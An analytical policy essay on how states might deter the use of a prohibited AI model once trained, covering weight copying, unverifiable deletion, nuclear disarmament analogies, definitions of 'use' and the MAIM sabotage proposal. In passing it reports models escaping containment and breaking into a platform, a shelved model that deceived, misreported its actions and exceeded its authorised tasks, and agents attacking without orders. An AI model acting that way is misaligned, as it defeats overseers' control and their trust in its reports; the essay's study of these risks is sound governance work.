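# Deterring the use of a prohibited AI model once it exists

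## Why a finished model changes what a threat can achieve

Proposals for international control of artificial intelligence (AI) focus mostly on the creation of models. States would agree not to train certain models, open their computing facilities to inspection, and face penalties for violations. No such agreement is in force, but a detailed draft exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that favours a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development.

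An agreement like this can fail if one party trains a prohibited model in a facility that inspectors never found, or its intelligence service steals a copy from a developer abroad, and the other parties learn of it only afterwards. The threats that backed the ban were meant to deter training, which has already happened. The other parties can now demand that the state give the model up, but whether any state could satisfy that demand depends on what a model physically is.

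### Training, weights and inference

A modern AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, the developer's computers pass enormous quantities of data through the model and adjust the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters. The definition covers later adjustments too, so a state that stole a finished model and then adapted it would also be training. Inference is the running of a trained model to get outputs, and it leaves the weights unchanged.

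According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), another MIRI paper, training a leading-edge model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the specialised chips on which AI runs), but only a few are needed to run it afterwards. Plans to verify a training ban rely on training needing so many chips, because thousands of expensive chips leave traces in sales records and electricity consumption, giving outsiders a fair chance of finding them. Once training ends, whoever has the model no longer needs to keep those chips together.

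### Why possession is hard to undo

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced models, describes a trained model's weights as in effect a single computer file. Barnett puts the weights of the leading openly published models at around one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone who obtains the file is in much the same position as the developer, without having spent hundreds of millions of dollars. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government would handle AI-related threats, quotes a more guarded judgement from researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, that in some but not all cases the weights would let a thief use the full model at a tiny fraction of the training cost. The exceptions probably matter more for a criminal group than for a state, which can hire engineers to build any supporting software the model needs.

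A large model exists in many copies from the start of training, because developers spread instances of the weights across many chips and save snapshots, called checkpoints, throughout the run. A possessor that sincerely wanted to be rid of the model would have to find and delete all of them, and even then it could not prove that no copy remained. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem". He argues that tamper-proof logs of the training would not solve it, because an attacker can sometimes recover weights from the physical behaviour of the hardware, and the developer has far better access to that hardware than any outsider. Surveillance that begins on the day the model is discovered would also miss a copy taken off-site a month earlier.

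Better hardware might eventually change this. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, raises the possibility that hardware-enforced custody of weights could help states make verifiable commitments about who has access to a model and where it runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping a model's weights at a few physical sites from training onwards, with security that protects against insiders and that another state can check. Both ideas require custody to begin as soon as the weights exist, so they would not cover a model that a state trained in secret, and if a model has been stolen, custody has already failed. The protection is also immature. According to *AI Security Priorities*, even the most advanced secure computing environments depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights.

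Even if every copy disappeared, the people who trained the model would still know which data they used, which settings worked and which promising ideas failed. To train it again, they would need chips but would not have to repeat their discoveries. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. The number who could lead such a project may be much smaller. The annotations to the draft treaty cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon research laboratory, who estimated in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a very large computing budget to develop a frontier model. Researchers are easier to keep track of when there are few of them, and the MIRI proposals include interviews and whistleblower schemes for this purpose, but these measures would not remove the researchers' knowledge.

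### South Africa and the uranium balance

South Africa shows what a state can prove when it gives up something physical. It built nuclear weapons in secret and later chose to abandon them. On 26 February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk ordered the destruction of six finished devices and a seventh that was incomplete. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* estimates that each of the six contained 50 to 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or 300 to 360 kilograms in all. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee in charge, recounts that dismantling began that July and was essentially complete a year later. The inspector Demetrius Perricos recalled in an interview published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, that South Africa melted the uranium into ingots and put them in a safe. South Africa then joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and presented the ingots to the International Atomic Energy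 Agency (IAEA) as part of its declared stock. It did not reveal the weapons until March 1993.

The inspectors had to find out whether the safe held everything. They could work it out because an enrichment plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, the isotope that makes a bomb possible. The plant only sorts it, so the quantities must balance:

U-235 in the natural uranium fed in = U-235 in the enriched product + U-235 in the depleted leftovers + U-235 lost in processing

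If inspectors know how much uranium went into the plant, how much was left over and how much was lost, they can calculate how much enriched uranium the plant produced and compare that figure with the declaration. Enough hidden uranium for a bomb would show up as a gap between the two.

The calculation was difficult in practice. Stumpf explains that the 270-odd cylinders of depleted uranium held more uranium-235 than the bomb-grade product did, and that nobody had measured them accurately because depleted uranium has little value. A modest error in the depleted total could swamp the bomb-grade total. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* says the IAEA reported "apparent discrepancies" in September 1992. A year later, after its staff had spent 21 months comparing operating records with declared output, the agency counted the former weapons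 material too and judged the declared amount consistent with what the pilot plant could have produced. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, writing in the agency's bulletin, stress that the work depended heavily on South African cooperation and on access to closed plants and their archives.

The same inspectors had more difficulty verifying everything other than the uranium. Kelley, the engineer who examined the weapons side of the programme, judges in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that the IAEA was well able to account for the material but not to verify the development and destruction of the weapons, because South Africa had already dismantled the devices and destroyed most of the records. A notice from the time of the inspections, archived as *South Africa* (2023), reports that South Africa claimed to have destroyed the drawings and computer software too. Inspectors could not check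 this by comparing quantities, as they could with uranium. The weapons scientists also still had their expertise, and the Carnegie Endowment (2004) still counted them as a proliferation risk and mentioned reports that some were working in the Middle East.

None of this was fatal, because a bomb design is of little use without uranium. An AI model has no such scarce ingredient. Copying the file uses up nothing scarce and leaves the original intact, so inspectors cannot detect copies by comparing inputs with outputs. A perfect record of every chip and kilowatt-hour would let an inspector establish that a training run had taken place and roughly how large it was, but not how many copies the possessor made afterwards. The possessor of a model therefore has the same problem proving what it holds as South Africa had with its drawings, except that the problem extends to everything it holds.

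Libya's nuclear programme also shows that intelligence agencies can miss a transfer of information. Kelley reports that Western agencies had a good view of Libya's dealings with the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but were still surprised to learn, when the programme came to light in 2003, that Libya had received drawings and instructions for a bomb.

### What a copy cannot do by itself

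Whoever has the model's weights must still load them into the memory of suitable chips before the model can produce any output. How much work it then does depends on the number of chips.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would forbid clusters larger than the equivalent of sixteen H100s, a common AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A standard H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen hold 1.28 terabytes, enough for one copy of a one-terabyte model with a little to spare. At sixteen chips per copy, a cluster of 10,000 could hold about 625 copies, and one of 100,000 about 6,250. These figures are rough, and compression and newer chips would change them, but an industrial cluster would still hold vastly more copies than a hidden one. One running copy might answer questions or help to plan an operation. A state that wanted the model to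 do the work of a ministry or a research institute would need a great deal of hardware. Other states can look for that hardware, and their success depends on how well they monitor chips.

In his paper, Barnett thinks it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. But he also notes that current systems become more capable when they run for longer on a problem. If dangerous results require a lot of running time, he says, they may be feasible only on large clusters that are already monitored.

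The protection is weakest when the model is good at AI research. Such a model could find more efficient methods through inference alone, and each improvement would reduce the hardware needed for the next model. Estimates of how fast the computation needed for a given level of ability has fallen range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, which is too wide a range to help much with planning. A few hundred chips used for AI research might matter more than many thousands used for office work.

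### The vocabulary of deterrence

Deterrence means discouraging an act that has not yet happened. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty that outweighs the gain, as a parking fine does. Stumpf gives a military example from the possessor's side. He says South Africa never planned to use its bombs offensively because its leaders recognised that this would bring massive international retaliation. He was an official describing his own government's restraint, so the claim deserves some caution, but his reasoning is a clear example of punishment deterring a state from using a weapon it already had. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, so that nobody bothers to try. Examples include a bollard that blocks a parking space and a hardened shelter that protects aircraft from attack.

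Compellence is the use of threats to make a state stop or undo something it is already doing. In August 1977 the superpowers discovered, apparently by satellite, that South Africa was preparing an underground nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. Under intense diplomatic pressure from them, South Africa's head of government ordered the site abandoned. The pressure stopped the part of the programme that satellites could see, but work continued elsewhere, and South Africa completed its first device with enriched uranium two years later.

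Compellence, unlike deterrence, requires that the target be able to show it has complied, since otherwise it has little reason to comply. A possessor that deleted its model but could not prove it might suffer the threatened penalty anyway. Iraq came close to this position. By 2003 it was cooperating extensively with inspectors, and by Kelley's account the IAEA was able to document thoroughly that no nuclear programme remained, but the invasion went ahead. If a state were told to delete a model, other states would have even less evidence that it had complied, because inspectors could not produce a comparable finding.

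A threat is credible if the target believes the threatening state would carry it out. Barnett sees a credibility problem in enforcing a training ban, because leaders may be unwilling to commit to military action against AI projects, though he adds that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably follow through. His answer is stronger before the model exists, when an attack on a half-finished training run can prevent it. Once the model exists, an attack on a possessor's data centres would destroy chips but leave copies elsewhere untouched, so a state that threatened to attack unless the model disappeared would gain rather little for the risk of following through.

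A red line, the stated act that triggers the response, works best when both sides can tell whether someone has crossed it, as with a ceasefire line on a map. The limit of 10²⁴ operations is clear in principle, because a training run either exceeds it or does not. Use of a model ranges from a closed laboratory test to an attack, and no comparable figure separates the two.

Most threats discussed for AI so far concern the development of models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a world in which states slow one another's projects by threatening to sabotage them. The draft treaty goes further and would authorise protective actions, up to destroying AI hardware, against either the development or the deployment of superintelligence. It treats the two together, but they need separate treatment once a prohibited model exists. Other states can then no longer deter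 its development and can hardly compel its deletion, but they could still threaten to respond if the possessor uses it. If a threat fails to stop a model's development, can states redirect it at the model's use, and would it work?

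## What counts as using a model

States that want to deter the use of a prohibited model have to say which acts would trigger their response. Broadly, using a model means running it for a purpose that the threat covers, but the states still have to decide which purposes to cover. A possessor might store the weights without running the model, run it in a sealed laboratory, deploy it in its ministries, sell access to it or attack a neighbour with it. The deterring states could draw their red line at any of these acts.

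| Red line | What the threat forbids | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Holding the weights at all | Only the knowledge of how to train the model again |
| Testing | Any running of the model, even in a closed facility | Keeping, copying and guarding the weights |
| Internal use | Work inside the state on research, planning or training a successor | Closed tests of what the model can do |
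| Release | Offering the model to companies, allies or the public | All secret work by the state, including work on weapons |
| Use against another state | Attacks, sabotage or interference abroad by means of the model | Economic use and every preparation for an attack |

### From storage to attack

If storing the model counts as using it, threatening to punish use amounts to demanding that the possessor give up the model. This fails because the possessor cannot prove that it has complied. Under any other definition of use, whoever makes the threat accepts that the possessor will keep the weights.

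A ban on running the model at all, even for tests, is the easiest rule to state because nobody has to judge what a run was for. But it would also keep the possessor from learning what its model can do. Other states may not want that, since a government that has never tested a model cannot know how dangerous it would be to rely on it. Yet if the threat exempts tests, the possessor can still get useful results from the model. For example, an engineer who tests whether it can find flaws in banking software ends up with a list of any flaws it found. Tests can also go wrong. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers.

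A possessor would probably gain most from using the model internally. OpenAI says its staff had GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it launched in September 2026, weeks before customers did. Some models may never be released. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), relaying an American report based on more than two dozen interviews, describes discussions at OpenAI and its rival Anthropic about keeping future frontier models inside the laboratories. It also reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, with help from a research version of Anthropic's model Claude. A threat that applied only after release would not deter work like this, or a state's secret work on weapons.

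Release itself is a matter of degree. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, paying customers were to follow within days, and OpenAI kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. A state making a threat against release would have to specify how many outside users are too many. The threat would also most affect the uses that other states mind least, such as customer service. Publishing the weights is the exception, because anyone could then copy the model, and no later threat against the possessor would control it.

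Prohibiting only attacks on other states would restrict the possessor least and resemble threats that states already make, but retaliation might come too late. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) criticises Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal under which the United States and China would deter each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. One objection is that acceptable use is only a short step from a decisive advantage. A state might let a model develop software on its own, which seems harmless, and then have it write a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal. If the weapon worked, the states that had threatened to retaliate might have little ability to do so.

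### Belfield's definition

Haydn Belfield, who has written on how states might respond to a rival's advanced AI, defines deployment as "use in a way that affects the world", whether materially, economically or politically. This includes releasing a system from a closed environment and implementing its recommendations. A government would therefore have deployed a secret model as soon as it acted on one of the model's answers. Storing a model's weights doesn't count as deployment, and neither does testing the model in a closed environment, as long as nobody acts on the results.

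Belfield's definition also includes starting a training run that will probably result in advanced AI, even though the model does not exist yet. He was examining a scenario in which a state would be able to deploy a single, far superior system within two years, while its rivals chose between accepting this, negotiating and threatening coercion. The start of the run may be the last point at which those rivals can interfere, so it makes sense to treat it as the dangerous act. Belfield finds gradual progress more plausible, but chose the abrupt case because it makes the tensions clearer.

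If the definition of use includes the training run that created the prohibited model, the possessor crossed the line before anyone threatened it, and the new threat only repeats the ban that failed. Leaving out all training would be worse, because the possessor could then use the model to build a stronger one. A sensible compromise would exclude the original run but include any later run that draws on the model, whether by starting from its weights, training on its outputs or using it to do research.

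Even with that fix, a use that affects the world is not necessarily one that other states should object to. Belfield expects most states to accept medical research, clean energy and animated films, and most to reject uses that promote a narrow ideology. Many uses fall between these. Research in fundamental physics could lead to new energy sources or new weapons, and he notes that even asteroid deflection might be dual-use, with both military and civilian applications. The deterring states could list forbidden purposes, but they would then have to judge what the possessor intended, which is harder to establish than what it did.

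### Hard cases

Suppose a state asks its model to design a missile, and two years later human engineers have built it and soldiers fire it. By Belfield's definition, the state deployed the model when the state began to carry out the design. If only attacks by the model itself count as use, the state violated nothing, because the model was not running when the missile was fired. The deterring states would presumably retaliate for a missile strike no matter who designed the missile. A threat against use therefore adds deterrence only if it applies earlier, while the model is doing the design work, which requires counting internal use as a violation.

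Strategic advice is harder to classify. Suppose a leader asks the model whether to blockade a strait, the model recommends it, and the leader orders the blockade. Belfield's definition covers this because the leader has implemented a recommendation. But if the general staff had independently proposed the same blockade, the model probably didn't affect anything. If the leader rejects the advice, there is no deployment. States could avoid these problems by forbidding any use of the model on military or diplomatic questions, whether or not leaders follow the advice. But a possessor might break that rule with one copy of the model on a handful of chips.

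When a model helps to build its successor, whether that counts as use is a question of degree. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the company's coding agents, models that carry out multi-step programming work without constant supervision, completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one, and the company says that humans remain central. A model in this role does not create its successor by itself, but may help it arrive sooner. The deterring states have good reason to count even partial help as use, because the possessor of a stronger model might no longer fear their threat.

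Defining use by purpose and defining it by effect give different answers when an agent attacks without orders. If use means running a model for a forbidden purpose, a state that gave its agent a harmless task has not used it against anyone, even if the agent then shuts down a foreign port. By Belfield's definition it has, because the port stopped working. In such cases, the deterring states would do better to judge by effect, even though they might then punish a genuine accident. If they excused unordered attacks, a state that has the model could call any attack an accident and would have less reason to keep the model contained.

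A possessor could also claim that its use of the model was purely defensive. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays two accounts of what a specialised OpenAI model did with Linux, a widely used operating system. CyberScoop says the model developed exploits, or working attacks, for 948 vulnerabilities in the system's core. TechCrunch describes a $1.2 million effort that prepared patches for 948 potential issues. Both accounts can be true, because an exploit is one way to prove that a flaw is real and needs a patch. CyberScoop says that the owners received reports of all the vulnerabilities and that all now have patches. A state that did the same work but kept the reports to itself would have a stock of attacks on other countries' computers.

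Using a model for defence can make aggression safer even when nobody diverts the results. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper points out that a state has a decisive advantage only if it can reduce the harm it expects from retaliation to a tolerable level. A missile shield designed by AI would do that. An exemption for defence would therefore have to be narrow. It might allow a possessor to repair its own civilian software, for example, but not to build a missile shield.

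A model may also influence other states without being used. Patell and Guest argue that rivals might take extreme preventive action if they merely perceived American AI as a severe threat, even if the feared capabilities proved impossible. Even systems with no military purpose can be perceived this way. They cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, a Go-playing program built by the company now called Google DeepMind. The Chinese researchers saw the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Smaller states might also make concessions to a state that possesses a prohibited model before it asks for any. No definition of use based on running the model covers these effects, and broadening one to cover them would again amount to forbidding possession. However, if the possessor threatens to use the model unless a neighbour gives up territory, the deterring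 states can treat that demand as a separate red line.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer can still do a lot with a model it decides not to release, as in the case of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved the model, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of its actions. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in remarks carried by Israel National News that the company wants development to be safe internally too, but sets an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users.

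OpenAI kept the model. 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, a Bulgarian report based on the *Wall Street Journal*, says that the company planned to create future GPT-6 models from the same base model. A Hungarian report, Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), says only that OpenAI may use the base for further training. A base model is what the initial stage of training produces, when a model learns general patterns from data. Later stages shape how it behaves. A developer that keeps the base can repeat the later stages without paying for the first one again.

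GPT-6.1 Astra was not a prohibited model, and OpenAI is not a state. If a possessor did the same with a prohibited model, whether that counted as use would depend on what the threat covered. The possessor would have complied fully with a threat against release, but would breach a threat against internal use once it began training a successor from the base. Belfield's definition would also count that training as use, provided the successor is likely to count as advanced AI.

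Further training of a base model should count as use, but keeping the model in storage should not. One could object that a base model in further training is raw material, since nobody is asking it to do a job. However, the later stages of training commonly include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that score well, so the model is running throughout. The possessor also ends up with a better model, and other states will care about that more than about the technical description.

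It is unclear from later news what became of this base. OpenAI soon released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that performed nearly as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after a brief pause, and had cut off their internet access. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the company's first public model rated "high" for self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI.

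Neither Bloomberg nor InfoCity reports whether OpenAI built GPT-6.2 Astra on the shelved model. The reported plan makes it plausible, but the new name and the seven-week gap don't show where the model came from. A threat that applied only to a named model would be easy to evade by giving a derived model a new name. The threat would have to cover everything derived from the prohibited weights, and the deterring states would need a way to trace what was derived from them.

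### Salami slicing

A possessor that wants to use its model despite a threat can proceed in steps so small that none seems to justify the threatened response, a tactic known as salami slicing. MIRI considers this a serious problem for red lines on AI development and notes that it already complicates deterrence over Ukraine and Taiwan.

The tactic works because retaliating also harms the deterring states. Suppose retaliation would harm them by 10 units, counting lost trade and the risk of war, and each new use of the model harms them by 1. No single use is worth retaliating against. After twenty uses they have lost 20 units, twice what they would have lost by retaliating, but the next use still harms them by only 1. In general, if each use does harm *h* and retaliating does harm *C*, with *h* smaller than *C*, a state that judges every use separately never retaliates. Its total loss after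 *n* uses is *nh*, which exceeds *C* once *n* is greater than *C*/*h*.

Small steps also let the possessor find out which uses other states will tolerate. It might run the model in a laboratory, then let one ministry try it on budget forecasts, then let the army try it on supply schedules. If nobody reacts, both sides come to regard the last use as permitted. A state that later objected to using the model to plan troop movements would have to explain why it had accepted its use for supply schedules.

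A sharp boundary makes gradual violation harder, because the first step across it looks different from every step before. Uses of AI offer few such boundaries. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October, and from 13 to 35 per cent on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Dan Hendrycks, one of the people behind the sabotage proposal, has suggested a red line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. A laboratory whose agents succeed at half, or even 80 per cent, of their tasks has not crossed that line. Human supervision could shrink to a formality before other states agreed that the research was fully automated.

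The line between permitted and prohibited uses can also lose its meaning even if the possessor never crosses it. MIRI points out that developers can extend a model's abilities considerably after its initial training, partly through the supporting software that lets it act as an agent. A use that other states tolerated one year might be much more dangerous the next, even if its official description had not changed.

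MIRI adds that a red line works only if the unwanted act is impossible without crossing it. It recommends drawing the line well before advanced AI exists, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. That is too early a line for a model that already exists, but similar reasoning favours one near the point where the possessor starts running it. The deterring states could permit closed tests on a stated number of chips and treat anything beyond that as use. The possessor could still gradually approach the limit, but both sides would know what it was.

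Another option is for the deterring states to keep a running total of small uses and respond to the total, so that they judge the twentieth use together with the nineteen before it. Both approaches commit these states to act over uses that have not yet hurt anyone, such as a ministry's budget forecast, and the possessor may doubt that they would risk a conflict over such uses.

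## The argument for threatening use instead of creation

When other states have failed to prevent a prohibited model and cannot make its possessor give it up, they might still be able to deter its use. The argument for trying has six premises:

1. The deterring states cannot reverse possession at a cost they would accept.
2. Most of the harm that the model could do comes through acts distinct from possessing it.
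3. The deterring states can see those acts and establish who was responsible.
4. They can still impose serious costs on the possessor after it has acted.
5. The possessor believes that they would.
6. The possessor also believes that they will spare it if it refrains.

Premises 1 and 2 explain why the threat should target use. Premises 3 to 6 have to hold for it to work.

### Whether possession can be reversed

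Courts face a similar problem with companies. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), an article on legal means of halting AI agents, the law can respond to an existing capability either by ordering the destruction of the model that has it or by prohibiting the capability's use. Deletion is hard to confirm, and further training may make a derivative of the model hard to recognise, so even an inspector with access to every computer the possessor owned might fail to identify a retrained copy.

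States could try force instead, but the danger depends on who has the model. They could seize or destroy the chips of a small country without nuclear weapons or strong allies, leaving the weights useless until the country found more chips. Doing the same to a nuclear power would risk a war worse than most of what the model might do. The states best able to train a large model in secret are mostly nuclear powers or their allies, so the premise that force is too dangerous probably holds in the most important cases. It is weaker for a poor state that has stolen a model and has few chips to run it on.

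Better design could also weaken the premise. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests developing models that run only on specific hardware, so that leaked weights would be hard to use elsewhere. Other states could disable such a model by destroying or withholding the hardware, without having to find every copy. The paper also suggests models that nobody can retrain for new dangerous abilities. Developers would have to build in these protections before a model was stolen, so they might help against a state that stole its model from a careful developer. A state that trained its own model in secret would have little reason to make it easier for others to disable.

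### Whether the harm comes through use

Weights on a drive do nothing by themselves, and a possessor usually has to do a lot of work before its model leaves anyone else worse off. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a deterrence specialist at RAND, expects many of the advantages of advanced AI to take years to materialise, because scientists must validate discoveries and factories must produce goods. He also expects AI to advance unevenly, so a state far ahead in one field may have gained little in another. If he is right, other states would have time to notice what the possessor was doing and respond.

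They would have much less time if the model could do AI research on its own. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls fully autonomous AI research an "intelligence recursion" and describes a single AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if research overall went only ten times faster, a decade of progress would fit into a year. A recursion is still a use of the model, so it does not refute the premise that harm comes through use. But this use would take place inside a data centre, and the possessor might be far ahead by the time the effects were visible abroad.

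Theft is a better counterexample, because a possessor that guards the model's weights poorly endangers everyone even if it never runs the model. The deterring states could include deliberate transfer in their red line, but carelessness is harder to deter because the possessor already wants to avoid theft.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that powerful states would see a rival's sole access to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, as an imminent threat to their existence. Their fear would come from what the rival might do with the model, rather than from possession itself. They would have much less to fear if they were confident that a threat would keep the rival from using it. The premise that a model does harm only through use therefore still holds, with theft as the main exception, but it offers the deterring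 states little reassurance about a model that can do AI research.

### Where the remaining premises could fail

The deterring states may not detect a harmful use of the model, or may not be able to tell who was behind it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that AI-assisted cyberattacks may be harder to trace, and that an attacker who expects to stay hidden has more reason to attack.

The premise that states can still retaliate has attracted a more formal objection. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches humans across most tasks, with a nuclear standoff. In its nuclear case, a state considering a first strike would win a prize *V* if the strike disarmed its rival, which happens with probability *π*. Otherwise it would suffer the cost of nuclear war, *D*. It pays a further cost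 *I* either way. The strike breaks even when

*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* = 0, or *V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *D* is 100 and *I* is 1. If the strike has a 10 per cent chance of disarming the rival (*π* = 0.1), the prize must be worth 910 to justify it, but at 90 per cent a prize of about 12 is enough. Nuclear deterrence works because submarines and mobile launchers keep *π* low. According to the paper, no such protection exists in the AGI race, because a state that gets AGI first and controls it will dominate the other in every domain.

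That conclusion depends on how much the model can do. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disarm a nuclear state. Nuclear command systems can be kept off any network, and an attempt to block every launcher would probably leave dozens of warheads usable. He also distinguishes a decisive advantage, which makes a state almost sure to get its way, from an overwhelming one, which lets it do so with almost no harm to itself. A state with only a decisive advantage could win a war and still lose several cities, so a threat of punishment might deter it.

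The possessor may also doubt that the deterring states would act, because they have just failed to enforce the ban on creating the model. However, a state whose power grid has been destroyed has reasons to retaliate that it did not have while a rival was training a model.

Finally, the possessor may doubt that restraint will protect it. If it expects the others to attack its data centres anyway, it has a reason to use the model while it still can. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes, though he concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

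### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, would act much earlier, as would his co-authors Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence might acquire weapons that leave nuclear deterrence intact but give it the upper hand in everything else, such as a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure all at once. Or it might neutralise nuclear weapons themselves, by locating submarines and mobile launchers or by shooting down missiles, and so gain what they call a strategic monopoly. If the state lost control of the AI, its rivals would be in danger too. Since both success and failure threaten their survival, the rivals would not wait to see which happened.

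Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each state expects others to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance. The rival states would begin with espionage, then secretly degrade the project's training, for example by tampering with data or damaging chips. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

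*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that an AI project would be hard to protect. Large data centres above ground cannot currently be defended against hypersonic missiles, and building underground would take three to five times as long and push the cost into several hundreds of billions of dollars. An underground site would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers. The paper therefore regards MAIM as the situation superpowers are already in, rather than a policy they would have to adopt.

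The standoff could still end in war if nothing is done to stabilise it, so the paper proposes several measures. States should tell each other which steps they would take and in what order. They should build data centres far from cities, improve their cyberattacks so that they don't need to use missiles, and agree not to fortify large AI projects. Inspections would help them avoid attacking data centres that only run consumer services. The inspectors might be AI systems that examine code on site and report only whether the facility is creating a dangerous model, which would protect commercial and military secrets.

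Hendrycks and Khoja point out that under MAIM, the prospect of sabotage can deter a project even if nobody could trace the sabotage, and that states would intervene as soon as a project looked dangerous, not in retaliation for an attack. If this worked, the deterring states would not need to identify an attacker or still be able to strike back after an attack, both of which a threat against use requires.

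Their main reason for acting early is that no promise about later use would be believable. They say an American promise that a superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do before building a superintelligence that would bind it afterwards, when ordinary international pressure would no longer apply. He raises the possibility of writing into the model's specifications that it must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block attempts to build a successor without that rule. But he thinks the United States may be reluctant to constrain itself so tightly.

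Rivals who threaten to retaliate against the use of a prohibited model don't have to trust its possessor. The disagreement with MAIM therefore depends mostly on how much rivals could still retaliate. Attacking a nuclear power to prevent the model would be reckless if the model gave its possessor a large but bearable advantage, but waiting for the possessor to use it would be just as reckless if it led to a strategic monopoly within months.

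Critics doubt that MAIM would work even before a model is finished. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He adds that neither would have reliable enough intelligence to justify starting a war, and he fears that both would become almost paranoid in watching each other and prone to strike by mistake. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favourable to deterrence, partly because mutual threats would slow both sides down. However, it warns that better surveillance may make covert sabotage impossible. If projects also became resistant to cyberattack, states could threaten them only with ballistic missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

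Delaney quantifies these doubts, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. Given that, he estimates about a 60 per cent chance that China would attack and delay American development by at least six months, and about a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives roughly a 25 per cent chance that all three claims hold. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, and the claims affect one another more than simple multiplication allows. Still, anyone who finds the estimates roughly right should want a plan in case sabotage fails or never happens.

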